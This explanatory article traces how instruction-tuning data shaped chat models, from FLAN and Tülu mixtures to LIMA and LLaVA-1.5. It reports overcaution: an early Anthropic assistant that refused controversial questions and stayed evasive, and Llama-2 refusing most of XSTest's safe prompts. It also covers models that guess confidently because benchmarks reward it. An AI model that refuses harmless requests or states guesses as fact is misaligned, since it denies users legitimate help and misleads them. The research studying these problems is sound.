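Anthropic's researchers collected data on harmful requests more deliberately for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with a model. In one, they asked for help and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two, which preference training treated as the worse one. The core dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons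 and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

This taught the model to decline, but too often. Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) says that the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. It attributes this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The overcaution thus came from human judgments collected for an assistant, and there is no sign that benchmark data contributed.

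### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure it. The test has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The chat version of Llama-2, used with Meta's default instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words like "kill" and misses what the person is asking.

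A model that never refused anything would score perfectly on the safe prompts, so the test needs unsafe ones too. An academic model with no safety training could score very well on half of the test simply because it doesn't refuse.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained models on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe responses. Adding a few hundred safety examples, around 3% of the mixture, made the models substantially safer without much effect on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models began refusing safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones.

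Because a small dose was enough, the academic collections could have included basic refusals without giving up many benchmark tasks. But none of the held-out tasks used to choose the mixtures rewarded a refusal, so those tests gave no reason to add refusals.

*The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoCoNot, a dataset that covers harmful requests as well as requests that are incomplete, that nobody can answer, or that treat the model as a person with a body and a private life. In some categories, GPT-4 wrongly complied with as many as 30% of requests.

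They found that training an already instruction-tuned model directly on such data could make it refuse too often and weaken its general abilities, while training with LoRA gave a better balance. The problem is difficult partly because the right response varies. A model should ask a question when a request is incomplete and correct the user when a premise is false, so a stock refusal would be unhelpful in either case.

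### Grading that rewards guessing

Benchmarks can also affect a model that never trained on them, because developers use the scores to decide which models and methods to keep. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. They compare the models to students who guess on an exam because a blank answer earns nothing.

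When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. This holds even for a question about someone's birthday, where p might be 1/365.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The guessing model wins by 64 to 60, although it has given the user 36 wrong answers. If the benchmark subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the abstaining model would win by 60 to 28.

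Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is BIG-Bench Hard, which researchers also used to evaluate Flan 2022. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an abstention may still score below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

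p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

#### An experiment with four models

A 2026 paper in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The researchers tried this on 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The error rates below follow from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty.

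| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5's errors fell by about two-thirds, but its accuracy fell by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score, whether or not errors carried a penalty.

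The result without a penalty makes the proposal look a little better than it should. In that condition the model was instructed never to abstain, so the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead. This was effectively a different method, much less likely to lower accuracy.

#### How much grading explains

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard. It doesn't show how much of a model's guessing came from past choices of this kind. To measure that, researchers would need to develop otherwise similar models under different scoring rules.

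Some guessing starts in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a base model will make errors about arbitrary facts even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that these errors survive later training because of how models are graded, though OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes their persistence only "partly" to grading.

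*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument alongside two others. One is a mathematical result that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The other is about preference training, in which human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. The three explanations are compatible but call for different remedies, and changing the benchmarks would address only one.

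The four models also guessed too often when the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Such penalties can't work properly as an incentive if a model misjudges how likely it is to be right.

The remedy also faces a practical objection. The Nature paper acknowledges that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to real use. Someone asking about a drug dose and someone settling a pub argument may phrase their questions the same way, and a good assistant would have to infer how much an error matters.

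### Abstention in recent models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, with questions that have unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training for step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average.

The result for reasoning fits the argument about grading, because reasoning training often uses right-or-wrong scoring directly as a training signal, rewarding the model for a correct final answer. However, the study doesn't isolate the reward as the cause, and a different reward could presumably give a different result.

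*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often current models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%, even though only a fifth of its responses were wrong.

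In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest rate on the v1.1 leaderboard is 4%, for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Developers can evidently reduce guessing a great deal. These models are several generations removed from FLAN, and the figures do not link their guessing to academic instruction data.

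A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, comes third with 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the best overall score but guesses fairly often when it doesn't know. It answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gets about 12% of questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. A model that often guesses can still rank first on a score that penalizes errors if it knows enough.

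## Rewritten answers, format instructions and the later use of the old tasks

Some developers replaced the academic collections because their answers were short and written to fit a task's format. Others had a stronger model rewrite the answers, or used each prompt to tell the model being trained what kind of answer to give. Those who kept the original data mostly used a smaller share of it, and some moved it to an earlier stage of training.

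### Replacing the data

Meta's developers began training the chat version of Llama 2, a family of language models released in July 2023, on public instruction data from Google's Flan work. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many third-party datasets lacked variety and quality, particularly for dialogue. The developers set aside millions of examples from these datasets and had annotators write 27,540 new pairs of requests and answers.

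One of the new requests is for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, and the answer gives each element its own line. Another is for a brutal roast with swearing, and the answer is a refusal that suggests constructive feedback instead. Academic datasets contain very little like either answer.

The paper reports that results "notably improved" but gives no figures, and it doesn't state how much of the discarded data was academic. Meta's developers clearly concluded that the third-party data wasn't worth keeping, but they didn't publish an ablation of FLAN.

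Meta's Llama 2 team needed fewer written answers than it had expected. When it compared 180 of the annotators' answers with the model's own, the model's were often about as good. The team then put more of the annotation effort into comparisons between responses and collected over 1.4 million of them, with an average response length of 234 tokens. Much of the chat model's manner may therefore come from preference training.

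In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used no preference training and far less data, training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples from these sources.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 274 |
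| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

Each of the 50 academic examples comes from a different task that involves writing, such as summarizing or paraphrasing. The researchers edited some of them to match the style of their own answers. They acknowledge that users probably ask for other things, but included the examples for variety. The 50 examples make up 5% of all examples and less than 1% of the answer tokens.

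Crowdworkers compared LIMA with five other models on 300 requests. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65%. None of the five was FLAN-trained, so the study doesn't measure what LIMA gained by leaving out most of the academic data.

Smaller experiments suggest why so few examples were enough. Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on questions and answers from Stack Exchange and had ChatGPT rate the models' responses from 1 to 6. Filtering the data for quality raised the score by about half a point, while using up to 16 times as many examples didn't raise it. In a separate test of live conversations, adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data increased the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%.

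Zhou and colleagues explain these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from ordinary text, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. If they are right, a chat model gains little from millions of academic examples, and a fairly small number of short answers could teach it the wrong format.

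*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) disputes this. It compares a Llama 3 model trained on LIMA with versions trained on 1,000 mathematics problems or 1,000 multi-step questions. The task-specific versions did much better on their own tasks. LIMA's examples seem to be enough to teach a model a good manner, but a helpful answer to an algebra question also has to be correct.

Writing replacement examples is also laborious, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as hard to scale up. Their set had only 13 examples of partly or fully refusing a request. The model trained on it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

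### Keeping the prompt and rewriting the answer

Having a stronger model write new answers to the old prompts takes less human work. Microsoft researchers did this in 2023 with Orca. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Orca as FLAN data with added model-generated explanations. An open reproduction called OpenOrca includes answers written by GPT-4.

FLAN includes a question about whether someone with a Canadian grandfather can get citizenship. The original target is "no". A rewritten answer could explain why and mention other routes, as in this invented example: "Not through your grandfather alone. The passage says that citizenship by descent comes from a Canadian parent, so you may qualify if one of your parents is a citizen. Otherwise, you could look into naturalization."

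The new answer gives a reason and mentions two routes that might still be open. It trains the model to stop after an explanation instead of after one word. It also raises the response ratio, which Necula and colleagues found to be the best predictor of a training example's value.

Rewriting the answer to an old task leaves the question, passage and subject unchanged, and the exchange still ends after one answer. Nobody asks for further help, such as help filling in an application, or describes their own circumstances. A model rewriting an answer may also write a convincing explanation for a wrong label, or introduce its own error if it isn't shown the label.

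The best evidence for rewriting in general is still Alpaca's higher win rate with GPT-4's answers, though its prompts were not academic. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) cite earlier work to raise a broader objection, that training on a leading model's answers mostly teaches superficial imitation of that model.

### Stating the format in the prompt

A third option is to keep the short answers and tell the model when to give them. The clearest examples are models that answer questions about images.

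#### InstructBLIP's short answers

*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied FLAN's approach to images. It converted 26 public datasets into instructions and used 13 for training. Many of these were visual question-answering datasets, in which a typical answer is a word or short phrase, such as the colour of a bus.

InstructBLIP has an image encoder, a language model, and a smaller component between them called a Q-Former, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Dai and colleagues trained only the Q-Former. To keep the model from learning to answer everything briefly, they put words like "short" and "briefly" in some of the templates for datasets with short answers.

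Format instructions did not fully work. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photo of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car. When asked "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail," InstructBLIP answered only "yes".

InstructBLIP could write longer answers than this. Dai and colleagues showed it what appears to be the same photo and asked, "What is unusual about this image?" The model replied with several sentences about the man and the danger of falling off. The wording may explain the difference, since "Is this unusual?" looks like a yes/no question from a benchmark.

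Liu and colleagues blame two features of the training. First, prompts in the style of "Q: {Question} A: {Answer}" don't say what kind of answer is wanted, so the model can learn to answer briefly in ordinary conversation too. Second, the language model was frozen, so the much smaller Q-Former had to control the length of the answer, and it may have lacked the capacity to do this well.

#### LLaVA-1.5's added sentence

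Liu and colleagues were improving LLaVA, which had the opposite problem. It was trained on GPT-4-generated conversations about images. It was good at conversation, but it tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions and did badly on benchmarks that required one-word answers.

Liu and colleagues wanted to add visual question-answering data without making the model terse. Other researchers had rewritten the answers in such datasets in a conversational style, which worked but was harder to scale up. Liu and colleagues instead kept the short answers and added the sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to the end of the questions. They also trained the language model instead of freezing it.

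The sentence could help because of how the training loss works. Suppose "What color is the man's shirt?" appears four times in the data, three times with the answer "Yellow" and once with "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." If the prompts are identical, the model gets the lowest loss by giving the short answer a probability of 75%, which makes it the most likely reply. If the three short examples include the extra sentence, the model can learn to answer briefly when the prompt contains that sentence and in full otherwise.

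Liu and colleagues changed a 7-billion-parameter model one step at a time, and each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above it. GQA requires short answers, MME has yes/no questions, and MM-Vet has open-ended questions for which GPT-4 judges the answers.

| Change | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | – | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| One question-answering dataset, VQA-v2 | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
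| The sentence requesting a short answer | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| A better connection between image and language model | 47.3 | 1355.2 | 27.8 |
| Four more datasets, some about text in images | 50.0 | 1377.6 | 29.6 |
| Questions about parts of an image | 50.3 | 1426.5 | 30.8 |

The added sentence raised the MME score by 127 points with no new data, but it lowered the MM-Vet score by 1.4 points. Adding VQA-v2 without the sentence had already raised the MM-Vet score by 2.2 points. The ablation therefore doesn't directly show that the sentence protected the model's conversational ability.

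The behavior of the finished model, LLaVA-1.5, is better evidence. About 467,000 of the 665,000 examples in its final training data came from academic datasets, all with requests for a particular format. The 7-billion-parameter version still scored 31.1 on MM-Vet, higher than the original LLaVA and InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5 also wrote a full paragraph when asked to explain the ironing photo in detail.

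A model can still hold a conversation after training on hundreds of thousands of short answers to questions about images. This suggests that the task did not cause InstructBLIP's terseness, and that the unstated answer format mattered more. But LLaVA-1.5's language model was also trainable, unlike InstructBLIP's. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to retrain InstructBLIP, adding only the sentence that states the answer format.

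The remedy also depends on the language model already understanding the request. Before any training on visual instructions, LLaVA answered the question about the shirt in a full sentence, but replied "Yellow." when the extra sentence was included. Later training only had to preserve this ability and extend it.

LLaVA-1.5 could also follow format instructions that it hadn't seen in training. VizWiz is a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos, some of which can't be answered from the picture. When Liu and colleagues told the model to reply "Unanswerable" if there wasn't enough information, its accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. Mentioning the option in the prompt also made a very large difference for FLAN-trained text models.

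#### Flan-T5 and Vicuna inside InstructBLIP

InstructBLIP also provides some evidence about the older text collections. Dai and colleagues built versions of it around Flan-T5, which had been trained mostly on academic tasks, and around Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on ShareGPT conversations. The Flan-T5 versions were better at multiple-choice questions, while the Vicuna versions were generally better at open-ended ones.

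On the multiple-choice test ScienceQA, for example, the smaller Flan-T5 version scored 70.4 and the smaller Vicuna version 60.5. On TextVQA, which asks about text in images, the Flan-T5 version scored 46.6 and the Vicuna version 50.1. Dai and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the language models and point to the difference in their instruction data. This is plausible, but Flan-T5 and Vicuna also differ in base model and architecture.

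### FLAN in later open models

Many developers kept the academic tasks and some of the original answers. The Allen Institute for AI documents its training data unusually well, so readers can trace changes in the use of FLAN through its models. The instruction-tuning rows in the table count all of FLAN's examples, including those with written-out reasoning.

| Model | Stage of training | FLAN data | Share of the mixture |
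|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (2023) | Instruction tuning | about 200,000 examples | 41% |
| Tülu 2 (2023) | Instruction tuning | about 100,000 examples | 31% |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Instruction tuning | 89,982 examples | 10% |
| OLMo 2, 50-billion-token mix (2025) | Mid-training | about 8 billion tokens | 16.6% |
| OLMo 2, 100-billion-token mix (2025) | Mid-training | about 17 billion tokens | 16.7% |
| OLMo 2, 300-billion-token mix (2025) | Mid-training | about 34 billion tokens | 11.3% |
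| Olmo 3 (2025) | Mid-training | 5 billion tokens | 5.0% |

#### Tülu 2 and Tülu 3

Tülu 2's mixture also included 30,000 examples from OpenOrca, which are based on FLAN. Around 40% of the mixture's examples therefore still had a prompt from FLAN, almost the same share as in the first Tülu mixture, but the answers changed more.

Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on the old mixture, the new one and ShareGPT alone. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models.

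| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 47.8 | 20.0 | 72.3% | 12.6% |
| First Tülu mixture | 49.2 | 37.0 | 64.5% | 39.9% |
| Second Tülu mixture | 50.4 | 34.0 | 73.9% | 7.0% |

The model trained on the second mixture did slightly better than the ShareGPT model at chat and much better at mathematics. A mixture can evidently contain almost a third academic data and still train a model that does well on AlpacaEval. But the second mixture differed from the first in many ways, including having more answers from GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't show whether using less FLAN helped. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the drop on GSM8K came from having fewer examples with written-out reasoning.

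*Tulu 3* (2024) lists FLAN under knowledge recall and says it was chosen for its diversity. The developers generally kept existing answers written by people or leading models, so most of FLAN's short answers presumably stayed. They also gave every answer token equal weight in the loss, so FLAN's share of the training signal was probably well below its 10% share of the examples.

The developers reused 12,141 of the FLAN prompts in preference training. Several models wrote new responses to each prompt, and the developers collected judgments of which were better. Much as in Orca, the academic dataset supplied only the prompts, and the model learned from comparisons of complete answers.

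The Tülu 3 ablations removed four other kinds of data, but not FLAN. Without WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the length-controlled win rate fell from 12.4% to 7.5%, and most other scores fell slightly. There is no equivalent figure for FLAN, so its inclusion in the mixture was based on the developers' judgment and earlier results.

#### Mid-training

The Allen Institute uses FLAN in mid-training its OLMo models, a stage after the main training on ordinary text and before instruction tuning. In this stage, developers train the base model on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data while gradually reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model.

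*OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives the composition of OLMo 2's three mid-training mixes. The smallest uses half of a 17-billion-token version of FLAN, and the largest uses all of it twice. The January 2025 update of *OLMoE* (2024), a related model, used the same 100-billion-token mix as OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter version.

These amounts are far larger than those used in instruction tuning. Judging by the average lengths in the first Tülu paper, Tülu 3's FLAN examples contain about 35 million tokens, and even the smallest OLMo 2 mix has more than 200 times as much FLAN text. If mid-training counts every token towards the loss, as base-model training normally does, the model mostly learns to predict FLAN's passages and questions rather than its short answers.

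*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) includes an ablation that comes close to isolating the effect of FLAN. The developers added instruction data to a mix of filtered web pages, reference material and mathematics. FLAN made up 6.7% of the new mix, and questions from Stack Exchange made up 0.5%. The MMLU score rose from 62.3 to 63.1, while a mathematics score fell from 52.0 to 46.5.

The loss was larger than the gain on MMLU, which was small. Every mix had the same total size, so the new one had a slightly smaller share of mathematics, which may explain part of the loss. The new mix also added a much smaller amount of Stack Exchange data. The developers removed FLAN documents that overlapped with their tests, so the MMLU gain is unlikely to come from memorized questions. These results don't show how FLAN affected the model's conversation.

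*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that FLAN made up 5.0% of a 100-billion-token mid-training mix, less than a third of its share in the OLMo 2 mix of the same size. The new mix includes a lot of synthetic mathematics and reasoning data.

Moving academic tasks to mid-training could plausibly keep the skills they teach while leaving the model's manner to later training. Flan-Alpaca wrote better after it trained on general requests, which fits this idea. But a direct test would need two models that train on the same FLAN data at different stages and then go through the same chat training.

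Researchers now also use FLAN to study training itself, as in the response-ratio experiments. *OLMo-Detect* uses the OLMo training data to test methods for detecting whether a model trained on a particular text.

No such history is available for most commercial assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their current training mixtures, so outsiders largely don't know whether they still use these collections, in what amounts, or with which answers. Meta's account of Llama 2 is more open than most, but it doesn't list the third-party datasets Meta discarded.

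### Instructions made from web documents

In *FineInstructions*, Patel and colleagues describe the academic collections as narrow and unrealistic, with too few templates. They replace them with about 18 million templates based on requests that people actually wrote, drawn from chat logs, search engines, forums and older instruction datasets, including FLAN.

The process has four main steps:

1. A language model removes the specific details from a request and leaves labelled slots in their place.
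2. A search system finds templates that suit a given web document.
3. Another model fills the slots and builds an answer from the document. At least 80% of the answer must be text copied from it.
4. A judge model rates each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers keep those that score at least 4.

For example, a request about removing red wine from a wool carpet could become a template about removing any substance from any material. Matching that template with an article about cleaning leather might produce a question about removing ink from a leather sofa, with the answer taken from the article.

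Unlike FLAN's answers, which are fixed in advance, these can be as long as the relevant part of the document. The result is more than a billion instruction-answer pairs, enough to train a model from scratch without other data.

Patel and colleagues report that this worked better than ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens, based on three benchmarks of response quality. It also beat earlier methods of turning documents into training data, including one that used a model that had learned to write questions and answers from academic datasets. The methods also differ in other ways, so the more realistic requests may not account for the whole improvement.

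Text copied from documents such as web pages can provide explanations, but not questions to clarify what the user meant. Patel and colleagues also filtered out harmful requests before making the templates, so their data, like FLAN, gives a model little practice in refusing them.
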